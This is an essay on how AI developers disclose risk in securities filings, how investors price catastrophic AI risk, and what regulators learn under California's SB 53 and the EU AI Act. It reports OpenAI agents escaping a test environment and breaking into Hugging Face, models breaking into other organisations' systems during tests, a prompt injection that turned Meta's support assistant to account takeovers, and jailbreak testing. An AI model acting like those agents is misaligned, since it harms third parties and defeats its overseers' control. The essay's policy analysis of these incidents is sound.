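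The best-known sentence in the filing supports his point about grammar. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems could pose existential risks, particularly if they "were misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy." The passive verbs leave out who would misuse the systems or allow them that autonomy, although Anthropic is one of the companies that decides how much autonomy to give its models. Elsewhere, in the September draft, it warned more directly that "our development of highly advanced models" could further increase the risk that its models cause harm.

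thezvi's criticism and the remarks about an extraordinary filing are compatible. Anthropic went further than other companies in naming the worst outcome, yet it may still have described that outcome as less likely, or less connected to its own plans, than its leaders believe. Only a probability would settle the matter, and securities lawyers would advise against giving one.

Shareholders alarmed by the warnings can sell their shares but have little power to change the company. According to thezvi, the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on normal matters.

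### Broader warnings from larger companies

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have filed annual reports for many years, and their AI warnings are usually much more general. Alphabet has told investors that its "evolving AI-related efforts may give rise to risks related to harmful content, inaccuracies". Microsoft warned early, in August 2018, that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and that datasets might contain biased information. Its January 2023 filing still included the sentence about flawed algorithms, shortly before its Bing chatbot began to make things up in long conversations.

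Meta's annual report of 29 January 2026 is more concrete, listing "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" along with the theft of source code and model weights. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Less than three months later, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to link Instagram accounts to new email addresses, which let them take over the accounts of public figures and well-known brands. Meta had warned investors about this type of risk. It revised the wording in its next filing but, according to Allmendinger and colleagues, added nothing about the risk itself.

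Tesla, which is not a frontier AI developer, has written more plainly about risk. It told investors in February 2021 that its vehicles "have been involved and we expect in the future will be involved" in accidents causing death or injury. Crashes are public and regulators investigate them, so Tesla would have gained little by being vague.

### How 9,001 incidents compare with the filings

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had supplied or used the systems involved. They sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and false information.

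For each incident, the researchers checked the company's latest annual report and any quarterly reports since. If a risk factor named the same type of risk, they counted that type as disclosed beforehand. They then checked whether the company disclosed it in its next periodic report, or reported the incident itself in one of the shorter filings companies make between periodic reports.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet's securities filings before and after the incident both warned of that type of harm. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, a type of harm that neither filing warned about.

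Only 1,901 incidents involved a company with suitable filings both before and after the event. They divide as follows:

| | Company had disclosed the risk type before | Company had not disclosed it before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed it at the next filing | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Did not disclose it at the next filing | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system breaks down, makes errors or comes under attack. They covered it for only 2% (four of 169) of what the researchers call social system harms, which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

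Short lists alone don't explain why large companies leave out social harms. The researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year to simulate disclosure that had nothing to do with the kind of harm. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed 29% of social system harms beforehand, compared with 1% in the real data.

### AI models as coders

Reading so many documents by hand would have taken years, so the researchers used two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident and passage and gave a supporting quotation for each label. Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently checked samples and the passages that Opus had labelled as disclosing an AI risk. The researchers settled disagreements by hand.

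A person also labeled 100 incidents and 100 passages. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Opus scored 0.92 against the person on incidents and 0.89 on passages. These scores are high, but 100 items are too few to reveal an error that is rare or confined to one type of risk. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence, since models from the same developer may make the same mistakes. Using Anthropic's models here creates little conflict of interest, because Anthropic had no filings in the sample.

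Matching by type of risk gives companies credit for general warnings. In a sample of 94 incidents that counted as disclosed both before and after, the models classified 89 of the warnings as describing the harm that occurred. But Opus classified only 46 of them as specific to the kind of system involved, and 26 of those came from Tesla. If the sample is typical, companies had given a specific warning before only about 22% of all the matched incidents.

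### Longer lists, few admissions

Companies now disclose more of the types of harm that occur. The share of incidents whose type they never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content affecting groups of people or society, the share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. For social system harms, it hardly changed over the same periods, going from 99% to 96%.

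This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because companies added the warnings at about the same time, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers counted 972 cases in which a company began to disclose a type of risk. More than a quarter of them fell in the first three months of 2024, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the company itself. A new warning is therefore mostly evidence that companies in general had started to worry about AI, and is weak evidence of whether the company that wrote it had become more dangerous.

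The text also changes little after incidents. When a company had already disclosed the type of risk, it left the passage unchanged after 45% of incidents and made only unspecific edits after another 44%. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) themselves, so an outsider who relied on filings would miss nearly all of them.

### Why the study says little about Anthropic or OpenAI

The study excluded three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents because no company involved files with the SEC. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and Anthropic was also among the unlisted companies with the most incidents. The study cannot show how well either would have warned investors. SpaceX listed only in June, too recently to have filed an annual report before the incidents in the data.

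Five companies, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft, account for 76% of the matched incidents. Most of them earn their money from things other than AI, so they have less reason than Anthropic to give AI risks a prominent place. Misuse by malicious people makes up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, often because the databases name no company. Yet misuse is one of the main dangers that frontier AI developers test for.

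The databases record harm that journalists have reported, so they leave out near misses and catastrophes that have not happened. Anthropic's S-1 may score higher than older filings on the study's measure because its 69,800-word risk section is likely to mention most types of harm. A higher score would not show that it describes any of them well.

### Should filings cover harm to everyone else?

The study bears on a dispute about what companies should have to disclose. Under financial materiality, the standard in US securities law, companies disclose what matters to investors. Under impact materiality, they disclose risks to the people their activities affect, even if those risks never cost the company anything. The European Union requires both in sustainability reports, an approach called double materiality. None of the ten topics in the EU's reporting standards specifically addresses AI.

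Defenders of financial materiality argue that harm to others eventually hurts the company through fines, lawsuits or lost customers, so a filing written for investors will cover it. The figures for system failures fit this argument fairly well, but those for social harms do not. A person who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, but it is hard to say who could bring a claim when false information spreads through a whole country. Fraud is also hard to reconcile with the argument. Companies never disclosed the relevant risk type for 42% of fraud and manipulation incidents, many of which involved outsiders misusing a company's system, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

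One proposal is that governments should make the harm expensive for companies instead of rewriting the filings. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine online services up to 10% of theirs. A reasonable investor would want to know about penalties of that size. Allmendinger and colleagues support this approach alongside impact materiality. But fines depend on a regulator finding out about the harm, and a very large company can cause many injuries without any of them becoming material. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type beforehand for only 8 of its 150 incidents.

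Others argue that securities filings should serve investors and AI regulation should protect everyone else. But the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to authorities but not to the public. Some evidence also suggests that publicity makes companies more careful. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

The mining example supports requiring specific facts more than it supports requiring longer lists of risks. Mine operators had to disclose their records, but an AI developer required to describe harms to society could add another 50 pages of things that might go wrong. Chakravorti's proposed Public Risk Statement would have the same problem unless it required figures or a record of past incidents.

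The study can't show how much a financial materiality standard misses, because the researchers observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. Some of the 950 undisclosed cases may have cost the companies nothing, while others may have caused losses that investors never heard about. For the most extreme dangers, the choice of standard makes less difference to which topics appear. A catastrophe that killed millions of people would probably ruin the developer responsible, so the risk is already material to shareholders, and Anthropic disclosed it. Neither standard, as it stands, would have required the company to estimate the likelihood of such a catastrophe.

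## How investors turn disclosures into a price

A securities filing describes risks in words, but an investor who buys a share has to decide what price to pay. That price depends on everything that could affect shareholders' returns, so outsiders cannot tell from it how large any one risk is.

A common way to value a company is to add up all the cash it will generate for its owners, counting money that arrives later as worth less. If the cash flow grows at a steady rate for ever, the sum is approximately:

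value = cash flow / (r − g + h)

Here r is the required return, the yearly gain investors demand for holding the share, and g is the yearly growth of the cash flow. The last term, h, is the chance each year that the company is destroyed and its owners are left with nothing. Adding h has the same effect as raising the required return, because owners receive each future payment only if the company survives until then.

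Suppose a company generates $60 billion in cash a year and r − g is 4%. With no risk of destruction, it is worth $1.5 trillion. Raising h to 1% cuts its value by 20%, to $1.2 trillion. But if investors also expect growth to be one percentage point higher, r − g falls to 3% and the value returns to $1.5 trillion. The table shows the value as a multiple of yearly cash flow for other illustrative combinations.

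| | h = 0% | h = 1% | h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| r − g = 4% | 25 | 20 | 16.7 |
| r − g = 3% | 33.3 | 25 | 20 |
| r − g = 2% | 50 | 33.3 | 25 |

A price of 25 times cash flow fits both a slower-growing company with no risk of being destroyed and a faster-growing one with a 2% risk each year, or 18% over ten years. A high price therefore cannot show that investors think the risk is low. This matters especially for AI developers, because a more capable model could both earn more and do more damage.

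Most accidents would not destroy a developer. An accident that cost a developer a tenth of its value would count for about a tenth as much in h as one that destroyed it.

The formula also assumes the cash is already coming in. Anthropic still made a net loss in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026), so its owners may have to wait years for their returns. If a company's cash flow starts only in ten years' time, a yearly risk of 1% cuts its value by about 28% instead of 20%, because the company must also survive those ten years. Analysts call the value of such distant cash flows "terminal value".

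### Losses that shareholders do not bear

Because shareholders have limited liability, they can lose what their shares are worth, but people the company has harmed cannot claim the shareholders' houses or savings. This caps shareholders' losses but not the harm to third parties.

In another illustrative case, a developer worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance each year of an event that would destroy it and do $20 trillion of harm to other people. The expected annual loss is $15 billion for shareholders and $200 billion for everyone else. Even if investors estimated the first figure perfectly, the price would contain no information about the second. If better safeguards halved the harm to others but left the company just as likely to collapse, the price would not rise.

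This can make a worthwhile precaution look like a bad investment. Safeguards that removed the whole risk for $20 billion a year would prevent expected losses of $215 billion, but shareholders would pay $20 billion to avoid losing $15 billion.

Compulsory insurance would shift more of the cost to shareholders. In this example, a premium equal to the expected harm to others would be $200 billion a year, more than three times the $60 billion that the $1.5 trillion company in the earlier example generates. The business would then be worth nothing to its owners. If insurers cannot cover a catastrophe, as Anthropic has warned, and the developer cannot pay either, the victims bear the loss.

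Many shareholders also own other companies, which a catastrophe would damage too. Index funds, which buy shares in every company in a market index, are the clearest example. Intropic, an analytics firm quoted in *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom*, estimated that by the end of the year they would buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered. Such a fund has a financial reason to want safer developers, but it buys whatever the index contains, so this preference does not affect the price it pays. It could try to influence Anthropic by voting, but the founders hold a majority of the votes on normal matters.

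### How an event study works

Since a price combines many expectations, researchers usually study how it changes after news. In an event study, they first use data from before the news to estimate how a share normally moves with the market. Suppose a share tends to move 1.2% when the market moves 1%. If the market falls 1% on the day of the news, the share is expected to fall 1.2%. If it falls 3% instead, its abnormal return is −1.8%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or spread slowly. They then average the totals across many companies or incidents, so that the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out.

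The method works best when the news has a clear date and surprises investors. It also requires a trading history, which a newly listed company lacks. Even a precise result measures only the change in what shareholders expect to receive, so an accident that does great harm to other people may have no visible effect on the share price.

### ChatGPT and badly prepared companies

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, tested whether the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 led investors to mark down companies that seemed poorly prepared for trouble with AI, such as data breaches, discrimination claims and lawsuits over faulty products. They measured preparedness with ESG scores that the rating company MSCI had issued by the end of October. They left out technology companies so that their results would reflect businesses that use AI rather than those that build it.

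From one trading day before the release to ten days after it, the average abnormal return was −2.9% for the lowest-scoring fifth of companies and about 1.0% for the highest-scoring fifth. After the researchers allowed for differences such as size and industry, the lowest fifth still did 2.3 points worse than the middle fifth, but the rest did not differ significantly from one another. Investors therefore seem to have penalised the worst-prepared companies more than they rewarded the best.

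The penalty was larger for companies with high exposure to AI. Ceccarelli and Wang measured a company's exposure by its AI staff, the tasks its workers do and the data it owns. The social part of the ESG score was the one that mattered, particularly data privacy. This makes it less likely that the scores simply identified well-run companies.

Their explanation uses a formula much like the one above, but adds an extra return that investors demand for bearing tail risk, the risk of a rare event with very large losses. This extra return is proportional to the chance of an accident multiplied by the square of the loss. A 10% chance of losing $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing $10 billion both have an average loss of $100 million, but investors would demand ten times as much extra return for the second. Investors who reason this way would care about a developer's worst cases even if its average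 losses were small, but only about losses up to the value of their shares.

Two other results support this explanation. Changes in analysts' earnings forecasts did not differ between high-scoring and low-scoring companies, so lower expected profits probably do not account for the gap. Ceccarelli and Wang also looked at put options, which insure against a share falling below a set price. Options covering extreme falls became relatively more expensive for low-scoring companies, though the statistical evidence for this was weak.

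Their estimate of the reward for bearing the risk is less convincing. Among AI-exposed companies, a portfolio that bought low scorers and bet against high scorers gained about 55% over 2023 and 2024, compared with about 16% for the same strategy among less exposed companies. With r − g at 4%, adding 0.2 percentage points to the required return cuts a company's value by about 5%, roughly the penalty for AI-exposed low scorers. A lasting reward of more than 20% a year would have required a far larger fall, unless investors were already demanding most of it before ChatGPT. Luck or a recovery from an earlier overreaction may explain much of the gain. The researchers put more weight on the difference between the two portfolios than on the size of the return.

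They repeated the test on OpenAI's brief removal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, which many observers attributed to a dispute over safety. Low-scoring companies again did worse, with the lowest fifth trailing the middle fifth by about 0.8 points. This result is useful support because the event revealed nothing new about how productive AI could be. But turmoil at OpenAI also threatened companies that relied on its products, so safety may not have been investors' only concern.

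The study shows that investors can use an outside rating to judge some AI risks to shareholders. It provides no direct evidence about developers such as Google and Meta, because it excluded the technology sector. It also considers only risks for which a company can expect to pay a fine or settle a lawsuit.

### What cyber incidents do to share prices

The closest well-studied comparison to an AI agent breaking into another company's network is an ordinary cyber incident. Several earlier studies found that such incidents cause small but statistically significant falls in share prices. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues tested whether this finding holds under better statistical methods. They narrowed 106,248 news headlines down to 167 incidents at 73 companies between 2012 and 2022.

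They corrected for two problems that can make chance price movements look like an effect of the incidents. Share prices in the same industry tend to rise and fall together, so 100 incidents at technology companies provide less evidence than 100 incidents at unrelated companies. Even the small average correlation in their data, 0.012, widens the margin of error by about a quarter for 48 companies. Share prices also swing more than usual around an incident, which makes a large average movement more likely to occur by chance.

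The table gives results for the three days around each incident. A t-statistic compares an average with its margin of error, and researchers usually treat values below about −2 or above about 2 as significant.

| Expected return based on | Incidents | Average abnormal return | t-statistic before corrections | t-statistic after both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The share's own average return | 167 | −0.89% | −1.95 | −0.16 |
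| The share's own average return | 126 | −0.79% | −2.33 | −0.27 |
| The market, company size and book value | 167 | −0.74% | −1.86 | −0.70 |
| The market, company size and book value | 126 | −0.78% | −2.43 | −1.03 |

The average fall is similar in every row, but after the corrections none of the results is distinguishable from chance. Cyber incidents may still have cost shareholders money, but the losses vary so much that an average over 167 incidents is very uncertain. The average data breach, for instance, cost shareholders $1.9 billion, while the median was $105 million.

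Data breaches were the only type of incident with a statistically significant effect, a fall of about 1.3%. The researchers tested eleven types, so one could have passed a loose test by chance. However, they cite a 2003 study by Campbell and co-authors, which also found that only breaches of confidential data hurt share prices. The paper's abstract also highlights a 5.2% fall for healthcare companies, but this estimate is not statistically significant in the paper's results.

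In *Is Prevention Better Than Cure?*, Cao, Matta and colleagues studied a much larger set of 1,912 breaches and did find that they reduced share prices. The fall was smaller if the company had previously emphasised preventing breaches in what it told investors, and larger if it had emphasised limiting the damage afterwards. Both effects were weaker when the disclosures showed strong signs of being written to impress. If investors react to AI incidents in the same way, developers have a financial reason to write about preventing accidents and say less about containing them, though people outside the company may need to know about both.

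Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding by Jiang and co-authors that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company has already disclosed the risk. Investors may have already lowered the price when they read the warning. But company size could also explain the finding, because large companies may list more risks and a single incident matters less to them, whether or not anyone reads the list. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could check whether prices fell when the warnings first appeared, but this would be difficult because many companies added AI warnings at about the same time.

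### Anthropic's valuation from October to its first trading day

Anthropic's listing gave outsiders their first public market price for a company that does little except develop frontier AI. The Paypers (2026) reports how prospective buyers changed their estimates in the weeks before the listing. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* reports the initial price range.

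| Date in 2026 | Event | Estimate of the company's value, or share price |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Investors give early estimates | Up to $2 trillion |
| Later in October | Anthropic briefs investors on its finances | $1.4–1.5 trillion |
| After 5 November | The Nasdaq 100 share index has fallen 6.4% | $1.2–1.3 trillion, with some investors at $1.1 trillion |
| Start of the road show | Anthropic sets an initial price range | $70–78 a share |
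| 18 November | Anthropic sets the final price | $83 a share |
| 19 November | Trading begins | Opens at $111.50 and closes at $97.17 |

The headline values are easy to misread because shares can be counted in two ways. At the first day's close, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, or about $1.8 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares promised to employees. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* puts the diluted value at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. At that price, the existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion.

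The Paypers does not specify whether the earlier estimates used diluted shares or existing shares only. The $83 price was higher than most investors had suggested in early November if the estimates used diluted shares, and slightly lower if they used only existing ones. They more likely used diluted shares, since the initial range of $70–78 implies a diluted value of about $1.3–1.4 trillion, close to the estimates at the time.

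The warnings about catastrophe probably did not cause the fall from $2 trillion. Reuters reported on the draft's risk factors in late September, and investors still suggested values of up to $2 trillion after that. The larger of the two cuts followed the briefing on Anthropic's finances.

This evidence is only suggestive. Anthropic also published its full S-1 in late October, so investors got detailed financial figures and the full risk factors in the same month. Some who had read about the draft may have taken its warnings more seriously once they saw the whole document. The $2 trillion figure was also the highest that investors had suggested, while the later figures were ranges, so opinion may have changed less than it seems.

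The second cut, from about $1.45 trillion to $1.25 trillion, was 14%. The Nasdaq 100's fall would explain less than half of that if Anthropic's value moved in line with the index, and nearly all of it if Anthropic's value moved about twice as much, which is plausible for a fast-growing, loss-making company. Nobody could measure how much Anthropic's value moved with the index, because its shares had never traded.

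Any of several other developments before the listing could have changed how much growth investors expected, how much return they required or how much regulation they feared. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which had invested in Anthropic, and the Democrats swept the US midterm elections, perhaps with help from opposition to data centres. Investors also worried about the debts companies had taken on to pay for AI.

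Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's shares rose 17% on the first day, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%. If r − g + h started at 4%, a reduction of about 0.6 percentage points would produce a 17% rise. Investors are unlikely to have learned overnight that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 0.6 points lower. Their opinion also changed during the day, since the shares had lost half of their opening gain by the close.

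Demand for the shares came partly from buyers who had little reason to study the risk factors. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors. Lukas Muehlbauer of IPOX, a research firm, said some demand might simply reflect a fear of missing out. The 980 million shares offered were about 5% of the diluted total, so a fairly small group of eager buyers could greatly affect the value of the whole company.

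Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one. They have close business ties with AI developers and may have wanted to strengthen a relationship with a customer as well as earn a return, so their purchase is weak evidence of what they think about the developer's safety.

### Developers without a share price

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares, so an event study of the incident would have to use indirect evidence, such as the share prices of companies that had invested in the developers.

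Observers would learn little from those prices. If a stake in a developer made up 5% of an investor's value, a 20% fall in the developer's worth would lower the investor's share price by only 1%, which is hard to tell from ordinary daily movement. An investor's share price can also fall because of its own problems, as Nvidia's did in November. The share price of SpaceX, which owns xAI, has the same drawback. According to Gulf News, SpaceX's value fell from $2.1 trillion after its first day of trading in June to about $1.95 trillion in November.

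Private share sales put a value on the developer itself, though usually only when it raises money. By November, OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new investment, so it could still ask for a very high price after the break-in. The Paypers reports that in October the company told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. At the end of November, unnamed insiders still put it at $50 billion. Private investors were therefore relying partly on a forecast that revenue had made little visible progress towards meeting. Investors who thought the company too dangerous could decline to invest, but they could not easily bet against it.

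A prediction market could in principle isolate a single risk, because its traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs, such as a court ordering a developer to pay damages within a year. The contract's price would estimate that risk more directly than a share price does, since it would depend much less on the developer's expected growth. But the price would be informative only if enough people traded the contract, and traders have no reason to bet on a disaster that would leave nobody able to pay them.

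### Can the market know more than its members?

Defenders of market prices argue that prices combine knowledge no single person has. A customer may have noticed that a model ignores instructions, a rival's engineer may understand why, and a lawyer may know what a resulting lawsuit would cost. If each trades on what they know, the price could reflect all of it, including facts missing from the developer's documents.

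This argument is strongest for risks that shareholders bear and that occur often enough for investors to learn from their mistakes. Ceccarelli and Wang found that companies with higher ESG scores before ChatGPT's release suffered fewer cyberattacks and data breaches in 2023 and 2024. Investors who sold companies with low scores were therefore using information that turned out to be relevant.

Investors may also respond to silence, as the theory of unraveling requires. *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings* (2025) found that companies that were silent or vague about AI faced market penalties, while those that adopted specific disclosures early gained an advantage. Only about 20% of companies mentioned AI in their annual reports for 2023, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024). But the first study is about genuine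 technological plans, which investors can later compare with a company's results, and they can't check a claim about a rare catastrophe that way.

Rare risks are also hard to detect in a share price. With r − g at 4%, a developer with a 0.5% yearly chance of destruction is worth about 9% less than one with a 0.1% chance. Anthropic's share price fell by more than that within its first day of trading, from a high of $115 to $97.17. A few hours of ordinary trading could therefore hide the effect of a fivefold difference in the risk of catastrophe.

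The people who know most about a developer's risk may not be able to bring that knowledge into its share price, because insider trading law stops employees from trading on important facts that the company has not published. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Outsiders could not infer much from such sales, because someone whose savings are mostly in one company has good reason to sell some shares even if they think the company is safe.

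Professional analysts do ask about safety. Trevor Noren asked whether model misbehaviour would limit Anthropic's growth, which was a sensible question for an investor but concerned harm to others only so far as the harm slowed the company down. On the day of the listing, Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research said that before the market could settle, it still needed to see OpenAI's next steps, events at Nvidia, the politics of data centres and Anthropic's own performance. He did not mention the behaviour of the models.

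Analysts can easily ignore the risk when they value a company. The brokerage Needham began its coverage of Anthropic with a buy recommendation and a target price of $150, 81% above the offer price of $83. If r − g + h was 4% at $83, it would be about 2.2% at $150. An analyst could justify the higher price by raising expected yearly growth by less than two percentage points, without changing any assumption about safety.

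## What regulators learn and how they act on it

Investors mostly have to judge a developer from what it publishes, but regulators can demand more. California and the European Union now require frontier AI developers to send officials some reports on third-party risk that are never made public. Officials sort these reports, ask the developer questions, and sometimes test a model or go to court. At several points they rely on the developer to judge whether its model, or something the model did, falls under the rules.

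### Who must report what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its heavier duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess that risk and report serious incidents. A 2025 Code of Practice explains in more detail how to meet these duties. Developers can sign it or comply in some other way.

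| Law | What the developer provides | To whom | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework | Everyone | Yearly review; important changes within 30 days, with reasons | All of it except redactions |
| SB 53 | Transparency report on a new model, often part of the system card | Everyone | By release | Summaries of the risk assessments and their results |
| SB 53 | Report of a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027, addressed to the legislature and governor |
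| SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and Code | Report on a model's systemic risks and safeguards | The European Commission's AI Office | By release | A summary, if publishing one is necessary to deal with the risk |
| EU AI Act and Code | Report of a serious incident | The AI Office | Without undue delay; the Code sets 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm | Nothing |

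Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not. But the developer writes the framework itself, and can change it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years.

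*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, notes that California's SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois' SB 315 adds an audit requirement from 2028.

### The developer decides what counts

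The first classification is of the model, by whether the computing power used to train it crosses a threshold. Regulators depend on the developer to report this, because nobody outside the company can easily measure it. California's lawmakers told the state's Department of Technology, which must recommend updates to the definitions each year, to consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission when its model crosses the EU threshold, but it may argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

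What regulators learn also depends on whether the developer has released the model. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to others, so a model that only its own staff use needs none. For internal models, the Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, which gives officials the developer's conclusions but no right to see the assessment itself.

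Incidents need the most judgement. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

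A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The law excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares from the $1 billion.

The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't clearly fit any of these definitions. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there were no reports of deaths or injuries. The last definition comes closest, since the agents escaped from a test environment. But OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the agents had deceived it, what the test was designed to elicit, and whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

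Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the break-in, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considered this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The deadline for a report also depends on the developer, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents to report than one that hardly looks. An official who compared the two by counting their reports would misjudge which was more careful.

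An incident report may contain very little. California's form covers the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers list how to sort incident reports among the questions California still has to settle. One of the writers has since joined the office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

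### Brussels asks questions

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in their dealings with the Office.

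One set of requests covered security, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

The requests' legal force is less clear. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but also says a company need not answer a simple request about an AI system, meaning a product built on a model. For models, the Office uses a different article of the Act, and each request must include a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer might therefore risk more by answering carelessly than by answering late.

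The EU AI Office had already read the developers' voluntary disclosures. It found those from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Both companies had published accounts of incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The companies chose which questions to address in those accounts, however long and detailed the accounts may have been.

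On 6 November the Office sent the two companies more questions about the incidents. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that both companies had filed incident reports, as the AI Act requires, but said the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture. The Commission still wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. It had learned of some cases from the press.

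Virkkunen said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is the uninformed manager problem from disclosure theory, except that here the manager has a legal duty to report. If Virkkunen is right, stricter reporting rules would only partly help, because developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed. Requiring developers to monitor their agents closely might produce more information than shortening the reporting deadline.

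Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act has exemptions for research, and the models were being tested. One of the two OpenAI models involved had not been released to the public, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the Commission's thinking who say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

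Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Its officials were still establishing what had happened more than four months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Regulators also have to decide how to treat a developer's own warnings. According to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen suggested that talk of AI wiping out humanity might be partly marketing, but added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That is a reasonable view for a regulator, but a developer's lawyers might conclude from it that the company should describe its next system as less dangerous.

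### Learning without the developer's report

A government can avoid some of these problems by testing models itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute does this, often before a model is released. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts tried to find a universal jailbreak for each, one that works across a range of requests, in this case about biological misuse. They needed about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one.

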